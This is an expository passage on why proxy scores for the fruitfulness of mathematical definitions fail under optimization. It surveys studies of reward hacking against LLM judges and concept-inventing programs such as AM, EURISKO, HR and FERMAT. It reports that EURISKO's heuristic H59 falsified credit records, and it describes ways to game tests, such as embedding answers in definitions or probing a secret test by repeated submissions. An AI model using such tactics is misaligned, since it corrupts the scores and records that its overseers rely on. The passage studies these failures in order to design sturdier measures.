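The problem is clearest in arithmetic, where answers can be checked. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using its own verdicts on its answers, without an answer key. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy was about 20% both before and after training. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without showing its reasoning. In an otherwise identical run that rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

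Other models also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of them, even though all three judges had to agree. Zhou got much better results by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to mark, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. A definition has no correct answer, but a judge in mathematics might do something similar by trying to prove a fixed set of theorems with the new definition before reading the proposer's argument for it.

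Testing how often a judge agrees with experts is not enough to choose one, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters to imitate a stronger gold judge. The largest agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers, scoring 0.88 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they trained models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, most of the models eventually got top marks from their own judge while their marks from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do better, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead the gold judge as well.

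One reason is that ordinary answers include many bad ones, which are easy to recognize. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward's accuracy among the best answers is what matters under optimization. A score that always ranks "prime" above "evenish" may do very well in a test, but it doesn't help choose between two serious definitions.

A flaw in a judge does no damage until a model produces an answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept any answer written outside the required box. A model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another check, only 5 of a model's 76,800 attempts were of the type that would have exploited a flawed judge, and the model never learned to produce them. A score for definitions could therefore work well for years while people propose the definitions, then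 fail once an AI system tries far more kinds of proposal.

### Where an imperfect proxy still helps

Imperfect scores can still be useful. In most of these experiments, the models actually improved before they got worse. A model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their strong judge was still improving on an outside medical benchmark when training ended, although that benchmark also uses rubrics. The damage is also limited when most answers are already good. Zhou shows that a judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. On one set of factual questions, where the model started at 89% accuracy, the judge did not overstate its accuracy at all.

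There is also little evidence that the errors of real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. Their favourable results also require the errors to be independent of true quality, and they caution that this is probably not the case.

A proxy is most useful for choosing which definitions to try, rather than which to adopt. In the earlier example of 1,000 definitions with normal errors, suppose a research group can run proper trials on only ten, and each trial reveals the definition's true value. If the group tries ten at random and keeps the best, its expected true value is 1.5. If it skips the trials and adopts the definition with the highest proxy score, the expected value is 1.6. If it tries the ten with the highest proxy scores and keeps the best, the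 expected value is about 2.7.

Trials also protect against enormous errors. In the example with ten accidents, definitions with undeserved scores would take all ten places on the list. Trying them would amount to trying ten definitions at random, so the group could still expect 1.5 from the best of them, while someone who adopted the top scorer without a trial could expect 0.

### What the remedies cost when results take years

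A proper trial of a definition's fruitfulness may take longer than anyone is willing to wait. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) reviews methods for making measures harder to game, along with their drawbacks. He warns that when the outcomes people care about come too late to measure, they have to use intermediate outcomes whose relation to the goal may be unknown. This is usually the case with definitions, and it makes some of the methods much harder to apply than others.

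The simplest remedy is to optimize less, for example by choosing at random among the top 100 of the 1,000 definitions instead of taking the first. This lowers the expected true value from 1.6 to 0.9 when the errors are normal, but raises it from about 0 to 0.8 in the case with ten accidents, because only ten of the top 100 scores are undeserved. It takes no extra time, but whoever sets the limit has to guess which case they are in. Yang and colleagues could see that their model peaked near step 240 only because they had a second judge. If the true score arrives ten years later, nobody can see the peak when it happens.

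Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger models' scores for the answers peaked. The signal takes little compute and is available immediately, but they have tested it only against other models' scores, which might be as wrong about a new definition as the training judge's.

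Developers often limit optimization by penalizing KL divergence, so that the trained model stays close to the original. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent the eventual decline. The penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could behave as before except that once in 10,000 answers it produces one with an undeserved score of a million. Its average score would rise by 100, though its behaviour would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores such a model can achieve any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

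Using several judges takes more computing but no extra time. In the example with normal errors, averaging three judges whose errors are independent raises the winner's expected true value from 1.6 to 2.3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 1.7. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging reduces noise but not a bias that all the judges share, and a model can learn to exploit that bias. Checking for a shared bias requires known outcomes, so the delay in getting them is a problem here too.

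It may be better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as compression gain on a fixed body of proofs and predictions about new data. Manheim recommends diverse measures but notes that they add little if people can exploit them all in the same way. He also suggests making part of a measure random. Yang and colleagues tried this by randomly ignoring 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, which requires almost no extra computation. Ignoring half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge on science questions late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

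Testing a score on new cases is a more direct way to check whether it still works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers adjusted on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. A fruitfulness score adjusted on a few famous definitions would probably show a similar drop when applied to others.

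Regularly retraining the proxy on fresh judgements should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round. Four rounds might take a few weeks when the judgements are opinions about chatbot answers, but they would take 40 years if we had to wait ten years in each round to find out which definitions had been fruitful.

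Testing on old definitions could save time because we already know whether they proved fruitful, but a current model's training data includes those outcomes. Fresh theorems or experimental data are easier to obtain and can show whether a definition helps with today's problems, though they would not have included the most important evidence for the Legendre symbol.

The remaining option is to delay payment until the results are known. Manheim also suggests deciding some details of the measure only afterwards, so that nobody knows exactly what to game. However, delayed rewards motivate people less, and a late choice of measure can seem unfair. At an interest rate of 5%, a prize of $1,000 payable in ten years is worth about $614 today. If Legendre had had to wait about 130 years for Artin's law, the prize would have been worth less than $2 at the start of the wait. Delay also doesn't stop gaming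 if the prize depends on citations, because people can keep buying citations until the prize is due.

A delayed reward hardly works as a training signal for an AI system. The developer would probably have replaced the model long before the first reward arrived, and could use the outcome only to train a successor. Each decade would provide few settled cases, and according to calculations by Aouad and colleagues, a proxy trained on so few cases could support only a little optimization.

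## Programs that invent concepts and score them

A program that invents mathematical concepts has to choose within seconds which ones to develop, but evidence of their fruitfulness can take years to accumulate. So its developer gives it an *interestingness measure*, a formula or program that scores concepts as they appear. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. They make good test cases because one can rerun the same program with a different measure, or with none, and compare the results.

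### AM and its numerical worth

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the best known of the early programs, for his doctorate at Stanford University. AM began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, but it had no concept of a number and could not prove anything (Lenat, 1976). Each concept had about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalizations, and most slots were empty at first. AM kept a list of tasks, such as filling in examples of equality, and repeatedly carried out the task with the strongest reasons for doing it. To carry out tasks, it used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which filled slots, added tasks or created new concepts.

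In Lenat's program AM, each concept had a slot for a number called Worth. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) shows a worth of 700 for the composition of functions and 800 for prime numbers. When AM composed two functions, the new function's initial worth was the average of theirs. Other heuristics judged features of the new concept itself. One treated an operation as more interesting if its results were the same kind of thing as its inputs, as when adding two numbers gives a number.

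AM reached numbers by weakening its definition of equality. It tested random pairs of sets for equality, and because hardly any were equal, a heuristic led it to look for weaker relations. AM defined two non-empty lists as equal if their first elements were equal and the rest of the lists were equal. Another heuristic created two weaker relations by deleting one condition or the other. One held between lists with the same first element, and the other between lists with the same length.

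Another heuristic replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so all lists of three things became the same list, T T T. Haase, who reimplemented part of AM, writes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that Lenat then named the resulting class "Numbers".

AM went on to addition and multiplication, and it obtained the divisors of a number by reversing multiplication. One of its heuristics was to study the inputs that give extreme results. This led it to numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. In Lenat's account, an early reason to value the primes was that the numbers with exactly three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians already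 knew all of this, but Lenat had not put it into the program explicitly.

AM's longest run took an hour of computing time and produced about 200 new concepts, about half of which Lenat judged reasonable. The quality then fell sharply. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile based on conversations with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts dropped from 62.5% to less than 10% after the first 200 discoveries. The 62.5% doesn't quite match "about half", and Lenat was the judge in both cases, but both accounts report the decline. AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. It also defined "prime triples", three primes in a row with gaps of two. The only one is 3, 5, 7, because one of any three whole numbers spaced two apart is a multiple of 3. AM conjectured that there was only one but had no way of finding out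 why.

Lenat attributed the decline to the heuristics being about sets. AM had defined pairs of primes in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, and so on through multiplication and addition down to the union of sets, the first concept in the chain that had relevant heuristics. The decline recurred after Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, and adding heuristics about geometry only delayed it. The scores were therefore a fair guide near the starting concepts but became a poor one further away, which is the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

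### Did the scores do the work?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that researchers in artificial intelligence built impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs supported, and used AM as an example. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure".

Haase's work shows that the heuristic that produced numbers ran successfully only once. It could recognize only a few simple ways of altering lists, and its output, a string of identical symbols, had no structure left for it to work on. A general rule that succeeds only once, at the most important step, is hard to distinguish from a rule written for that step. Accounts also differ on how AM found the primes. Haase says that it noticed that some factorizations of numbers were pairs, and doesn't mention extreme numbers of divisors. Both accounts could be true of different runs, but a reader can't tell which heuristic led to the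 primes.

Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which stressed how AM represented its concepts. AM stored them as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a program that defines a good concept often gives another good concept. For example, deleting one condition from equality gave "same length". This explanation is plausible, but it implies that much of AM's success came from the language in which Lenat wrote the concepts, and that the worth numbers may have contributed little.

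In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) counted three different explanations that Lenat had given over the years for AM's results, and noted that nobody had tested any of them rigorously. He hypothesized that AM's operations produced so many interesting concepts that almost any search would have found plenty. As evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose set of operations produced addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force. This is suggestive, although Shen may have chosen operations that were likely to lead to those results. Lenat also reported in his thesis that AM "withstood many kinds of 'de-tuning'", as one would expect if the exact scores mattered little.

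A hit rate of 50% is weak evidence for AM's interestingness measure because we don't know the hit rate when the program chooses concepts at random. If that were 45%, the measure would have added almost nothing. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work had built on AM and that others had found its behaviour hard to replicate.

### EURISKO and the heuristic that took the credit

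Lenat thought AM had declined for lack of new heuristics, so he designed its successor, EURISKO, to invent them. Each heuristic in EURISKO was a concept with slots and a worth between 0 and 1,000, and other heuristics could modify it.

Some of these scores rested on better evidence than AM's. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes how the program of that name designed fleets for Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, by running thousands of simulated battles. Energy guns started with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 after the battles showed that a ship could cheaply carry enough armour to stop them. EURISKO's fleets won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the first win, because every morning he deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked.

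Even these scores measured only success in the game. Under its rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Such finds, which Lenat called "unrealistic loopholes", helped a player win but were no use for designing a real ship.

Another loophole was in EURISKO itself. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, but Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. Monitoring the program eventually showed that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's version, the heuristic looked for the most valuable concepts and put its name in their "My Creator" slots. In both versions, EURISKO rewarded heuristics for creating valuable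 things but identified the creators from a record that the heuristics could edit.

H59 falsified only the record of what had found the best conjectures. The conjectures themselves may well have deserved their high scores, so inspecting them would not have exposed H59. The same could happen in a formal library if an AI system received credit for useful definitions and could also edit the log of which system proposed them.

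Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. That protects the record but doesn't improve the measure, because a heuristic that really did create hundreds of overrated concepts would still earn a high worth.

In mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and kept about 200 that it scored as interesting. Human inspection later supported this choice. The program found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat also noticed that many of its "new" concepts were equivalent to old ones, so a program of this kind needs a way to recognize duplicates.

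### HR and the numbers it invented

HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh developed in the 1990s, used a much smaller set of general rules for building concepts and explicit formulas for scoring them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* restates five of its measures:

- Novelty depends on the share of concepts in the theory that have exactly the same known examples. A low share means that the concept is novel.
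- Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs the concept takes.
- Applicability is the share of known objects that are examples of the concept.
- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept.
- Productivity is the share of concepts in the theory that the program built using this one.

Some of these measures have little to do with fruitfulness. Compare "evenish" (even or equal to 35) with "prime". Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 51 are evenish and 25 are prime, so evenish scores higher on applicability. The two concepts tie on parsimony because each takes one input. They also tie on novelty if no other concept in the theory has the same examples as either of them.

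Comprehensibility does better. The rules in the 2025 paper can define primes from "divides" in two steps, by counting a number's divisors and requiring the count to be two. "Evenish" takes about seven steps, largely because the rules include "and" and "not" but not "or". Adding a rule for "or" would cut this to about four, so the score depends partly on the developer's choice of rules. The score also favours short definitions even when a longer one is better, as Dedekind's definition of an integer was.

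Productivity comes closest to Carnap's idea because it measures what a concept leads to. It is a usage count that starts at zero, like those from Mathlib. But in HR, the program that reads the score also selects which concepts to use. If it gives priority to productive concepts, it builds more from them, which raises their productivity further.

How often a program builds on a concept can be a misleading measure of how fruitful the concept is. Suppose a program has two equally good concepts, each with a weight of 1. At every step it chooses one with a probability proportional to its weight, builds something from it, and adds 1 to that concept's weight. In the long run, the first concept's share of the new constructions is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In one run out of five, one concept gets more than 90% because of early luck. Averaging over many runs would correct for luck,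 but not for a preference that is the same in every run.

HR's best-known invention is the *refactorable numbers*, which are divisible by the number of their own divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and is divisible by 6. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a square. This is true because an odd number has only odd divisors, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of them. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 5 for 15, so their count is odd only if one divisor pairs with itself, which means the number is a square.

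The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians look up sequences they come across, accepted the refactorable numbers. Its editors thought the sequence worth recording, but that doesn't show that anyone needs the concept to prove anything else. The encyclopedia contains hundreds of thousands of sequences, many of which have led to little further mathematics. Acceptance is also weak evidence about HR's measures, because people chose which of the program's inventions to submit.

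It later emerged that the mathematicians Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had defined the same numbers in 1990 and called them tau numbers. HR was therefore not the first to invent them, but the earlier definition is arguably better evidence for the concept than the encyclopedia entry is, because people who knew nothing of the program had found the concept interesting enough to study. However, a concept can be natural enough for two parties to invent independently and still not be very fruitful.

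### FERMAT and measures that a search can improve

Lenat and Colton wrote their interestingness measures by hand. FERMAT, the system that the 2025 paper introduces, lets a language model improve them by trial and error.

FERMAT is an environment in which a program builds up a mathematical theory one step at a time. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it passes the conjectures to an automatic prover called Z3, with a limit of two seconds for each. The program can start with only zero, equality and the successor function, which gives the next number. Repeating the successor function gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. Multiplying a number by itself gives squares. The rule for "there exists" turns multiplication into divisibility, since *x* divides *y* if there exists a number *z* with *y* = *xz*.

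The number of possible steps grows very fast, so the program needs a measure to choose between them. It scores every definition it has and picks a few, favoring high scores. It then tries some of the steps that use those definitions, scores the results, and picks one to keep, again favoring high scores.

To judge the measures, the researchers compiled a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures in number theory, mostly from an introductory textbook. The program gets a reward of 1 for producing an item on the list and 0 for anything else. Each attempt lasts 60 seconds. A second list has 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

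The researchers' own method, EvoAbstract, has a small language model from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, write measures as short Python programs. It runs them in FERMAT, shows the model some of the most successful ones and asks for improvements, for 64 rounds. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful pieces of the successful programs and stores them as functions for later programs to use. FunSearch, an earlier method, works in the same way without this last step. The table gives the mean number of listed items that the program found in one attempt:

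| Measure | Start from zero and successor | Start from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 measures | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

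The row for random choice provides a baseline that AM never had. The choice of measure matters a great deal in FERMAT, at least from the arithmetic start, where FERMAT found about five times as many items with the evolved measures as with random choice. Comprehensibility was the best of the hand-written measures. The paper gives no separate result for productivity, the measure closest to fruitfulness. Novelty did no better than chance overall. The novelty formula, as printed in the paper, gives higher values to concepts with more duplicates, so if the program preferred high values, it was rewarding repetition.

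The measures that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt did badly because they tended to reward concepts with many connections and a long chain of construction steps. Anything built from such a concept has an even longer chain, so the program produced more and more convoluted definitions and moved away from those in the textbook.

EvoAbstract's best measure for the first start combines about ten features, including depth, connections, age, and the balance between examples and counterexamples. The search rediscovered something like productivity, since the largest weight, 0.2, goes to an "influence" score based on how many concepts a concept was built from and how many the program has built from it.

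The difference between 24.0 and 22.4 is not evidence that EvoAbstract is better than FunSearch, because both figures are averages of four runs and EvoAbstract's runs had a standard deviation of 10.5. FunSearch did better from the other two starting points. EvoAbstract tended to improve faster at first and then stall, apparently because the stored functions made the model's later programs too similar.

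The count of 24 is about 13% of the list, and the list deliberately includes several versions of some concepts. For example, it defines even numbers both as those divisible by 2 and as those that are double some number, so a program can earn two points for what a mathematician would call one concept. The search also selected measures by their performance on the same list that the table uses, so part of the gain may reflect that particular list, or luck, as with the definition of burnout that best fitted 200 nurses.

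### The overrated equals sign

Even the best evolved measures gave the concept "equals" far too high a score. FERMAT needs equality early on to reach other concepts, so a high score for it helps at first. But the score stayed high long after that, and the program filled its theory with redundant or vacuous statements. For instance, it might record that no number is equal to both zero and one, and then that no number is equal to both zero and two.

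The reward does little to discourage vacuous statements. Each one earns 0, the same as a failed attempt at something better, and the only loss is the time spent producing it. A measure can therefore badly overrate equality and still win if the program using it reaches enough listed items within the minute. Subtracting points for statements that follow trivially from earlier ones would help, but the program would have to detect them. The researchers found that checking all definitions for equivalence took too much computing as the theory grew.

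FERMAT also stalled at about the point where AM did. Starting from arithmetic, it found powers and primes, but by then the theory was so large that the program rarely took a useful next step with primes. In the finite field it constructed the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but it didn't find the conjecture that the result is always zero.

A more basic limit is that the reward gives no credit for a valuable concept that isn't in the textbook. FERMAT's rules can produce the refactorable numbers in about three steps from "divides". If these numbers are not on the list, they earn 0, as "evenish" does. A concept that went on to transform number theory would also earn 0 if it were not on the list. With more computing power, a search would find measures that lead the program to the textbook concepts more efficiently, and time spent on other interesting concepts would count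 as wasted.

A measure that finds old concepts might still be good at finding new ones. A fairer test of this would be to remove from the list everything mathematicians discovered after 1800, evolve a measure on the rest, and count how many of the later items it finds. Even then, the language model that writes the measures would have been trained on text about the later mathematics.

### Solving problems with and without a concept

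The with-and-without test suggested for formal libraries doesn't require a list of approved concepts, so it can give credit to a new one.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, writes short programs to solve tasks such as sorting a list. It then looks for pieces that the successful programs share and adds a piece to its library as a new function if the compression gain, calculated for programs instead of proofs, is positive. In one case DreamCoder invented a function that finds the *n*th largest element of a list, and could then sort a list by finding the largest element, the second largest and so on. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding an equivalent program by brute force in the original language would take far longer than the age of the universe. With library learning switched off, DreamCoder solved fewer new tasks. Compression on old tasks therefore predicted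 usefulness on new ones, at least when the two sets of tasks were similar.

Later systems had language models write the libraries, and their developers reported similar improvements. In 2024 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two of these systems, LEGO-Prover, which collects lemmas for formal proofs, and TroVE, which collects Python functions for mathematics problems. The developers had reported higher accuracy for both, but the systems hardly ever reused anything in their libraries. Further experiments suggested that most of the improvement came from self-correction and from comparing several attempts.

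Suppose a model has a 30% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and building the library gives it a second, independent attempt. Its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, even if it never opens the library. The version without the library must therefore get the same number of attempts. It also helps to record whether the model used the concept, and to test an irrelevant library of the same size.

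Lisa Schut and colleagues used teaching as the test in a 2023 study of AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that might correspond to chess concepts, and collected positions in which each pattern was strong. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on the stronger version's moves in those positions. They counted a concept as teachable if the weaker version got better at choosing the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same pattern, and improved more than it did when trained on random positions. They also discarded concepts that already seemed common in human games.

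Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles, which is encouraging because nobody had to put the concepts into words first. But with only four players and no comparison group studying other puzzles, practice could explain some of the improvement, so the comparison between the two kinds of pupil program is more convincing. In both experiments, the right answer was AlphaZero's move. That standard is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero plays so well, but most sciences have no such authority to check answers against.

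### Definitions that contain the answers

With-and-without tests are harder to game than usage counts, but a proposer can still game them by putting the answers into the definition. For example, a function in a program library could be a table of solutions to the test problems. A solver with access to the table would get every test problem right, but the table would be useless for anything else.

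In mathematics the trick can be less obvious. Uniform convergence is a useful concept because it helps mathematicians prove that certain sequences of continuous functions have continuous limits. Suppose someone calls a sequence of continuous functions "nicely convergent" if it converges and its limit is continuous. The theorem that nicely convergent sequences have continuous limits then takes one line to prove. A test that rewarded short proofs would score this definition higher than uniform convergence, although the definition only moves the conclusion into the assumptions.

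To prevent this, whoever runs the test should state the target theorems entirely in the old vocabulary. One target might be that a particular infinite series of functions has a continuous sum. "Nicely convergent" doesn't help, because showing that the series meets the definition requires proving that the sum is continuous. Uniform convergence helps, because one can often prove it just by checking how fast the terms shrink.

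Counting a definition's length against it also discourages tables of answers. A table of 1,000 answers of 20 symbols each adds 20,000 symbols to the library, about as much as it saves. Keeping the test problems secret is a better protection, but a proposer who can try repeatedly can still work out the answers. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and only the total score is reported. The proposer can submit a table with "yes" for every question, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 101 submissions, the proposer knows every answer. An AI system in training could make that many submissions in minutes, so each round needs new problems.

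The result also depends on the solver. A strong solver that is not given the definition may come up with it anyway, and the test will then show no benefit even though the definition was essential to the solution. A weaker solver might be able to solve the problem only when given the definition. As AI systems get better at mathematics, good definitions that are easy to come up with will therefore score lower and lower on this kind of test. They can still be scored by the computing time they save, but that figure will also change with every new model.
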